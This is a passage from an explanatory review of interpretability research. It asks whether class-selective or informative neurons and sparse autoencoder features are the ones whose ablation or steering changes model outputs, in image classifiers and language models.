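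The team set feature maps to zero because holding them at their means did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. In the language models studied by Li and Janson and by Pochinkov and colleagues, means usually did less damage than zeros. The difference may arise because ReLU makes zero a normal activation. If a feature map is already zero on most pictures, setting it to zero changes nothing for those pictures, while holding it at its mean adds a small false activation to all of them.

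### Damage to a few classes

For the same reason, zeroing a feature map that responds only to beds can change predictions only for pictures that activate it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). One of their networks was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place.

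Removing one feature map that responded to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Since there are 365 classes, these two losses together lower the average by only about 0.1 points. Removing a map that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half of the maps lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

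When a neuron is removed, the largest of the 365 class losses will look big partly by chance, even if the neuron has no special class. Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing random weighted combinations of all the feature maps in a layer. The largest class losses were smaller than those from removing single maps, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

They confirmed that a map's selectivity is a poor predictor of the overall damage from removing it, but found that removing more selective maps tended to cause a larger loss of accuracy in the worst-hit class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put this rank correlation at about −0.22 and called it relatively weak. It is negative because accuracy falls further as selectivity rises, and it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks. Some highly selective maps were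 critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

Selectivity was much better at predicting which class would lose the most accuracy when a feature map was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from a map's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, using maps from three copies of AlexNet. On maps from two other copies, it was right 38.1% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

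They also removed feature maps in groups, each time choosing the map whose removal would most hurt performance on a given class. The first five removals lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and the first ten by more than 40, while random removals had a negligible effect. This shows that a class can depend heavily on a few maps, but those may not be the most selective ones, because the researchers chose them by the damage their removal caused.

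How much a class depends on single neurons also varies with training. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, removing a map from that layer reduced accuracy on individual classes much less than it did without dropout, but removing one from the layer before it reduced accuracy more.

### Removing many neurons, one layer at a time

*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) allowed for redundancy by removing more and more neurons, in order of how informative or selective they were, and comparing the damage with that from removing neurons at random. It used networks without convolutions, counted hidden units as neurons, and averaged results over 35 to 50 trained copies of each network.

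They recorded only whether a neuron was active (t = 1) or silent (t = 0), and defined its selectivity as

largest value over all classes y of: sum over t of P(t | y) × log(P(t | y) ÷ P(t))

This is zero if the neuron is active equally often for every class, and high if it behaves very differently for at least one of them.

When they ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the neurons with the least mutual information did more damage than removing random ones, and much more if the network had trained with dropout. When they ranked each layer separately, the result generally reversed for networks with ReLU, and removing the most informative or selective neurons in a layer did more damage than removing random ones.

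Amjad and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Four invented neurons illustrate it:

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| G | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| H | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more selective neuron matters more, but across the whole network, the two most selective neurons matter least. Real networks can show the same pattern because neurons in later layers tend to be more selective, but removing them does less damage than removing early ones.

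The paradox can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately and found no positive relationship in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. But they removed one neuron at a time, and their networks used convolutions and batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues found a much weaker link in their own networks when they added batch normalisation or replaced ReLU with another activation function.

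Silent neurons also make the link look stronger than it is. In the third hidden layer of one CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were ever active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing the other 180 made almost no difference. Any measure that ranks active neurons above silent ones would have predicted this. In the fourth layer, by contrast, the network failed only after about 250 neurons were removed, although 100 of those were enough for full accuracy, so even very informative neurons were individually dispensable.

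### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show only how a finished network copes without a neuron that was present throughout its training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, wanted to know whether networks have to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore added a term to the loss that training minimises:

loss = prediction loss − α × average selectivity

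The added term, called a regulariser, penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. The average covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective to distinguish the classes.

Selectivity could fall a long way before accuracy suffered:

| Network | Images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
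| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | fell by about 1% |

Below about 0.10, ResNet18 became less accurate than it was without the penalty. Even the smallest reward for selectivity significantly lowered its accuracy, and a large one cut it to about 25%.

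A network could avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. As the penalty grew, even these became less selective on average, so the networks had lost some selectivity, not just moved it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, which suggests that much of the selectivity there had spread across neurons instead of disappearing.

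These experiments show that a network can learn to classify well with much less selectivity than usual, but selective neurons may still matter to classification in a network that trained normally. Similarly, language models can be trained without massive activations, but these activations are often vital to models that have developed them.

### Selective neurons early in training

It is unclear why networks learn so much selectivity if they can do without it. To investigate, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked the selectivity of ResNet-50's feature maps over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

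They next applied a strong penalty (α = −20) to the early and middle layers, starting at different times. The network remained less accurate throughout training when the penalty was present from the beginning, but was almost as accurate as without it when the penalty began after one to five epochs. A weak penalty (α = −1) made little difference even from the beginning, which fits Leavitt and Morcos's earlier results. Early selectivity is helpful but perhaps not indispensable, since a network slowly recovered if the researchers lifted the strong penalty after the first few epochs.

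Ranadive and colleagues also removed feature maps at different stages of training. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective maps first did less damage than random removal at every stage, though it did more damage in the first epochs than later. In the last group of layers, removing selective maps did more damage than random removal throughout training. They conclude that the selective neurons in earlier layers of a finished network are mostly left over from the start of training. But they measured overall accuracy across 1,000 classes, so these neurons could still matter to a few classes.

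Their explanation is that a new network behaves almost like a linear function, so later layers can reuse class-selective signals from early layers as a crude shortcut to the answer. Activations in early and late layers were much more similar in the first epochs than later, but this doesn't prove that the network used the shortcut.

### Neurons that probes favour and ablation barely touches

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared ablation with probes in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each image class, they sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by two properties: selectivity, measured as the unit's average activation on that class minus its average on other classes, and the unit's average activation on all images.

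They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class. They also set each group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. The probes did best with units that were much more active for the class than for others, and with units that were much less active for it. Most of these groups had little effect when removed. Removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active overall did most of the damage. Removing this group from one layer of AlexNet pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, the drop was at most 60 places in any layer. The pattern was less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where removing other groups also did substantial damage.

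The two methods can disagree about units that are less active for a class. If a unit is usually active but outputs zero for juncos, a probe can use that zero to recognise a junco. Setting the unit to zero on a picture of a junco changes nothing, because it is already at zero. Mean ablation, which Hayne and colleagues did not try, would set the unit to its average activation instead. That would remove the information the probe uses, so these units might look more important.

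They suggest that earlier studies found weak links because they ranked neurons by selectivity alone, which mixes very active neurons with nearly silent ones. This is plausible, but they also measure selectivity by the difference in average activation, not by the index that Morcos and colleagues used. A unit whose activation averages 10 for one class and 6 for the others has a difference of 4 and an index of 0.25. A unit that averages 1 and 0 has a difference of 1 and the maximum index of 1. Measuring selectivity by differences therefore favours units with large activations, and setting large activations to zero changes the next layer's input more than setting small ones to zero.

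### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations

Researchers often decide what a neuron responds to by looking at the few pictures that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a neuron's effect on predictions occurs on those pictures. They removed each feature map of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every picture in ImageNet's validation set. They then ranked the pictures by how strongly they activated the map and added up the sizes of the changes.

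| Pictures with the strongest activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 pictures) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 pictures) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

A picture in the top 0.2% has between seven and eight times the effect of an average one, but these pictures are so rare that nearly all of the effect comes from other pictures. The effect is more concentrated in later layers. The top 10% of pictures account for 39.4% of it in the last group of layers, compared with 12.4% in the first layer.

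One feature map near the output responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A researcher who saw only the images that activate it most would call it a snow neuron and might not expect its removal to affect predictions about dogs. But the figures may overstate how widely the effects spread, because Oikarinen and Weng count both improvements and losses, and many tiny changes can add up to a large share.

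### Recent tests and what remains open

In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the size of weights, which had seemed a better guide to importance than selectivity. They treated each weight as a neuron, so their results don't transfer directly to feature maps. The largest 10% of weights overlapped by at most about 25% with the 10% whose individual removal lowered accuracy most, compared with about 10% for two unrelated rankings. The overlap may be low partly because of noise: CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so accuracy can change only in steps of 0.01 percentage points, and many weights probably have the same measured effect.

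They also removed weights in bands and retrained the network. Without the largest 10%, accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below its original level. Removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% caused nearly all of this lasting damage, and the network almost fully recovered from losing the other large weights.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) used LAPE, the measure Tang and colleagues applied to languages, to select class-specific neurons in an audio model. Removing these neurons affected music and emotional speech classification more than removing random ones. It also improved accuracy for country and pop music, so averaging over all genres would again hide part of the effect.

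A high selectivity score is not enough to show that a neuron is critical to an image classifier. The score can help predict which classes the network will classify less accurately without the neuron, especially if the neuron is near the output, but researchers have to remove the neuron to measure how much accuracy falls. The strength of the link between selectivity and lost accuracy depends on the layer, the training method and the number of neurons removed together.

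It is less clear whether single neurons are the right units to rank. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an experiment that would help settle this. A researcher would remove neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, and check whether accuracy on round objects falls in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. The researcher would then remove combinations of neurons selective for the same feature. If removing the combinations did more damage, the network would rely more on them than on the individual neurons. Zhou and colleagues compared single feature maps only with random combinations, which is a much weaker test.

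## Language models: neurons that encode a property and neurons that change the output

In image classifiers, researchers usually measure a neuron's effect as lost accuracy. In language models, they can test more precisely whether changing a neuron alters one property of a word, such as its gender, without altering the rest of the word. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used such a test in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* to find out whether the neurons that best reveal a grammatical property are also the ones the model uses for it.

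They mainly studied M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and treated each of the 768 entries of a layer's vector for a word as a neuron. They ranked the neurons in layers 2, 7 and 12 for properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages, which gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. All three ranking methods are information-based. The linear method uses the weights of a linear probe, the Gaussian method uses greedy selection with a Gaussian probe, and the Probeless method uses differences between mean activations.

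### How well the top neurons predict the property

Researchers had usually judged a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top ones and measuring its accuracy. But that accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by testing every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They also tested each ranking in reverse and a random order.

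In almost half of the 156 combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. In other combinations, the Gaussian probe failed and the linear probe had the same kind of advantage. Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorisation, since it was also better at learning random labels for words.

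When the same probe was used to test every ranking, the Gaussian ranking was still the best for choosing small sets of neurons. Even the linear probe was more accurate with the first few neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with the first few from the linear ranking. The linear ranking was better for large sets, and Probeless usually did worse than both.

### Zeroing neurons and shifting them

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top neurons and looked at the model's output. They used only English, Spanish and French, because they needed software that could analyse the grammar of the predicted words. They gave M-BERT each sentence with no words hidden, so it would normally output the word already at each position. A successful intervention would produce another form of the same word, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps".

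Setting neurons to zero did very little. In most combinations, zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not increase errors. Zeroing 600 to 700 caused many errors, but most of the wrong outputs were meaningless punctuation marks. In some combinations, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons changed the property more successfully than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

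They had much more success with a method they call translation, which shifts each selected neuron towards its typical activation for a different value of the property:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the new value − mean for the old value)

The factor α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked. These are the results for the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest for Spanish gender in layer 2:

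| Change to the 50 neurons | Same word with a different gender | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0% | 1% |
| Shifted | 37% | 49% |

Zeroing these 50 neurons suggests that the model doesn't use them for gender, but shifting their values by a large amount suggests that it does. The likely reason is redundancy. If many of the other 718 neurons also encode gender, the later layers can still get it right when the 50 are zeroed. A large shift adds false evidence that can outweigh what the other neurons encode.

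The shift can also take neurons far outside their usual range. If the top neuron averages 1 for masculine words and 2 for feminine words, shifting it adds 8, which raises its value for a typical masculine word from 1 to 9. The 37% therefore shows that later layers respond to a strong gender signal in these neurons, but not how much they relied on the ordinary signal.

The rankings also performed differently under this intervention than with probes. For each ranking, Antverg and Belinkov shifted more and more neurons until the success rate stopped rising. The table gives some of the success rates in layer 2, with the number of neurons shifted:

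| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |

The tests in M-BERT covered 24 combinations of language, property and layer. Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of them, and the linear ranking had the highest in the other five. The Gaussian ranking, which had picked the best small sets of neurons for probing, came last or tied for last in 22. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless, and the Gaussian ranking again did worse than both.

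Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. But the test favours Probeless, because the size of each shift depends on the difference between two means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. Its top 50 neurons therefore move a word's vector further than any other 50 would. The test can put the Gaussian ranking at a disadvantage, because that ranking may select a neuron whose means are close together but whose activation varies so little that it still indicates the gender. The test hardly shifts such a neuron. Comparing the rankings at the same total shift would show how much of the difference in their results comes from the size of the shift.

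### Agreement between ranking methods

Although rankings can fail in different ways, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons. The overlap is explained by which methods they compared. They used six methods to rank the neurons in three BERT-type models for properties such as part of speech. Two were Probeless and the Gaussian ranking. A third, IoU (intersection over union), counts the words that have the property and also activate the neuron above a threshold, then divides by the number that do either. The other three, Lasso, Ridge and elastic net, are linear probes that differ only in how they penalise large weights. Lasso concentrates the weight on a few neurons, Ridge spreads it over neurons with similar activations, and elastic net combines both penalties.

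Six methods form 15 pairs, and only the closest pairs reached 60%. These are the highest overlaps they report for parts of speech in BERT, using the top 10 to 50 neurons:

| Methods compared | Overlap of top neurons |
|---|---|
| Elastic net and Probeless | 66% |
| Elastic net and Lasso | 64% |
| Lasso and Probeless | 55% |
| Probeless and IoU | 30% |
| Ridge and any other method | 29% |
| Random neurons and any method | under 3% |

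The Gaussian method did not overlap substantially with any other. Elastic net agreed with Lasso, which is unsurprising because their formulas differ by a single term. Its agreement with Probeless is more interesting because Probeless doesn't train a probe, but both methods tend to select neurons whose average activation differs between words with the property and words without it.

None of the six methods measures an effect on the model's output. Fan and colleagues excluded methods that select neurons for their role in a prediction. Their result therefore shows that some information-based rankings agree with each other, which is compatible with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses.

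Fan and colleagues propose judging a method's ranking of neurons by how well it agrees with other methods' rankings, on the theory that neurons selected by several methods carry more information. They wanted a new standard because a probe's accuracy barely distinguishes good neurons from random ones. For parts of speech in BERT, a probe trained on 100 random neurons was 92% accurate, compared with 96% for one trained on the top 100 from Probeless. They acknowledge that several similar methods can outweigh one that has found different but equally informative neurons.

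Agreement between methods may still help researchers decide which neurons to test first. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared LAPE, which uses only activation frequency, with a method that uses the whole distribution of activations and can also find neurons whose negative activations signal a language. Interventions were most effective on the neurons that both methods had selected. Agreement predicted this effect, but the researchers had to intervene to establish it.

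### Looking up an internet address

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked the same neurons by the information they carry and by their effect on the output. They gave five language models a short record containing a website's domain name and its IP address (its numerical address), then asked for one of the two. The prompt always contained the answer, so the models only had to find and copy it.

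They first searched for attention heads that mattered more for this task than for control questions, and kept between one and nine heads per model. Their neurons are the single entries of these heads' output vectors. The output-based ranking uses zero ablation:

ablation score = average of [log p(answer) − log p(answer with the neuron set to zero)]

Here p(answer) is the probability of the first token of the correct answer. The information-based ranking divides the neuron's activations into eight bins and measures how much the bin reveals about the type of prompt:

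information gain = H(Y) − (sum over bins b of P(b) × H(Y | b))

Y records whether the prompt asks for an address from a record or asks an ordinary arithmetic question, and H is the entropy.

The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models:

| Model | Heads kept | Top neurons in the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | same neuron |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | same head, different entry |
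| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | different heads |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | same head, different entry |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | same head, different entry |

Agreement on the head means little for some of these models. Qwen3-8B had only one head to choose from, and Gemma-4-E2B had two.

Kadir and colleagues then tested how much information the top neuron in the ablation ranking carried. They trained a detector on its activation to recognise prompts that ask for an address from a record, and compared it with detectors that used a random neuron from the same head or the full output of all the kept heads. They also applied the detectors, without retraining, to 500 real internet records from a different source and 500 trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5:

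| Model | Top neuron | Random neuron | Full heads | Top neuron, new data | Full heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.727 | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.633 | 1.000 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.680 | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.675 | 1.000 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

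On the original data, the neuron with the largest ablation effect was also an excellent detector in four of the five models. The two kinds of importance therefore overlapped more than the difference in top-ranked neurons suggests. If several neurons carry nearly the same signal, small differences determine which one ranks first on each measure.

In Qwen3-8B, the top neuron was hardly better than a random one, although its head worked perfectly as a whole. Kadir and colleagues take this as a sign that the head spreads the signal over many entries. The ablation ranking may instead have been mostly noise, because Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.9999. At that probability, lowering the answer's logit by 2 reduces its log-probability by less than 0.001, so a neuron could have a real effect and barely change the score.

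A separate experiment fits this explanation. Kadir and colleagues replaced the kept heads' outputs at the last token with those from a control prompt. The log-probability of the answer fell by 0.103 in Qwen3.5-4B and by 0.020 in Qwen3.5-9B, but did not fall measurably in the other three models. The two rankings agreed on the top neuron only in Qwen3.5-4B, where the effect was largest. Measuring ablation effects on the answer's logit would show whether the rankings agree more often when the score is more sensitive.

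The rankings also measure slightly different things. A neuron can have a high information gain because it distinguishes any question about a record from arithmetic, even if it doesn't help select the right address. The results come from a single run per model, so it isn't known whether the same neurons would rank first in a second run.

The single-neuron detectors mostly failed on the new data, and three scored below 0.5. In Qwen3.5-9B, the detector usually gave trivia questions higher scores than real records. A neuron can thus separate two sets of prompts perfectly without encoding the property the researcher had in mind. The full-head detectors did much better, but both Gemma ones still flagged about one trivia question in six. They also flagged every question about an address when there was no record to look it up in, so they were responding partly to the wording.

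A detector can also miss information that the model uses. The researchers added to each record a number for how long other computers may store it, then asked the model for that number. The detector for Gemma-4-E4B flagged none of these 200 prompts. Yet copying the kept heads' outputs from such prompts into prompts with an unrelated question raised the log-probability of the correct number by 2.54, compared with 0.09 for random heads. The heads carried the number, but in a form that a detector trained on addresses didn't detect.

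### Features that detect words and features that promote them

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now study features found by sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's vector x as a combination of a few directions from a list of many thousands:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstructed x = W_dec a + b_dec

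The encoder, W_enc, computes each feature's activation. The function σ keeps most activations at zero, and the decoder, W_dec, contains the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature is a learned direction that combines many entries of x, and it differs from a neuron because the language model doesn't compute it as a separate unit. But like a neuron, it has an activation and an output direction, which raises the same question of whether its activation predicts its effect. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, which makes the encoder a detector.

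Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, defined one score for what a feature detects and another for what it promotes. Both scores start from the 20 tokens whose logits the feature's decoder direction should raise most, according to the model's output matrix. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list:

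input score = (top activating tokens on the list) ÷ (all top activating tokens)

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token from the list that the model now ranks highest. They calculate

P = (1 − rank of the token ÷ size of the vocabulary) × probability of the token

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without amplification

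One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Moderate amplification didn't make the model produce the expected words, and strong amplification made it repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its expected words are forms of "hair", and amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

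Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Those that did often promoted a word that goes with the one they detect. For example, a feature whose list begins with "contact" made the model write "lenses".

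This pattern may depend on the model. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, while Llama 3.1 uses separate matrices. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each feature's encoder with the matrix that reads tokens and its decoder with the matrix that scores them. In the early layers of Llama 3.1, many encoders matched a coherent group of tokens, but almost no decoders did. The input score takes its list of tokens from the decoder, so in Llama 3.1 it could miss early features that clearly detect a word.

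### What a low output score leaves open

The output score tests only whether a feature promotes the words on its list. A feature that lowers the probability of certain words, or makes the model less confident, could score close to zero. So could a feature that affects which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng point out that such a feature need not match any word on either side. Only about a quarter of the Gemma 2 features they examined had decoders that matched a coherent group of tokens.

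For features of that type, however, the decoder predicts the effect well. Liu and Deng removed 100 of them in each of several layers and measured the change in the logit of the token each feature matched best. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a comparable feature without a coherent group of tokens. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

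Using a single neutral prompt is another limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the effect of steering varies between prompts and can even be the opposite of what was intended. A feature that has no effect after "In my experience," may therefore have one after other prompts.

Arad and colleagues designed the score to choose features for steering. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of words from the list in a generated text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of this gain is built in, though, because features that produce words from the same list get higher output scores.

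AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A separate language model grades each text from 0 to 2 for whether it contains the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction, and the harmonic mean of the three grades is the final score. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
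| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when they compare their filtered features with the figures published with AxBench. Filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. They suggest their unfiltered scores are higher than the published ones because they sampled different instructions or the grading model is inconsistent. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail the test, so the filtered average covers an easier set. The improvement is still good evidence that a feature's effect on the output is a better guide to steering than the text that activates it.

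### Combining activations with gradients

The output score ignores the text that the model is currently processing. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, instead looked for the features that mattered to a particular answer. They used questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, and scored each feature by its activation times the gradient of the answer, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. For comparison, they also ranked features by average activation alone. They then set the highest-ranked features in layer 9 to zero and counted how many answers were still exactly right:

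| Features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The difference was much larger in later layers. In layer 31, removing the largest number of top-ranked features left 69.5% of answers intact under the activation ranking and 6.5% under the gradient ranking. Removing the same number from the bottom of either ranking left over 96% intact in every layer tested.

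On average, only 18% of the top 51 or so features by activation were also among the top features by gradient. Comparing different questions about the same passage helps explain why. The questions shared 90% of their top features by activation, so those features mostly reflected the passage, but they shared only 50% of their top features by gradient. A feature can be very active because the passage is about weather, yet contribute nothing to the answer "gravity" when the question asks why rain falls.

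The experiment gives the gradient ranking an advantage, however, because Shu and colleagues zeroed features on the same questions they had used to estimate the effect of zeroing. They also tried to make the model give the answer to a different question about the same passage by replacing the original question's top features with those for the other question. This worked in at most 8.0% of cases with the gradient ranking and 4.6% with the activation ranking.

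### Why a better information score would not solve the problem

To avoid reusing questions, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose features on one set of prompts and removed them on another. Removing features chosen by gradients had larger effects on the new prompts than removing those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

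Among single features whose removal changed the output at all, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91% to 97% of cases, across four pairs of model and autoencoder. A linear probe was right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than random guessing, probably in part because the probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change when a feature had been active only at earlier tokens.

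In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the feature that an information-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although this altered the model's activations only a quarter as much as removing the first. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the mismatch between rank and effect but doesn't show how common it is.

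They also prove that no score calculated only from recorded activations and outputs can determine the effect of an intervention in general. Such records show how the output changes along the directions in which activations vary naturally, and an intervention may move them in a different direction. The four-neuron network, where A has an output weight of 0 and B has one of 2, provides a simple case. Now consider a second network in which A and B exchange these weights:

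y = 2A + 0·B + 2C + 3D

A and B are equal on both inputs, so the two networks have identical activations and outputs. Any information score must therefore give A the same value in both. But when x = 1, removing A leaves y at 5 in the first network and lowers it to 3 in the second, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The gradient of y with respect to A reveals this difference without an ablation because it depends on the weights as well as the recorded activations. It is 0 in the first network and 2 in the second.
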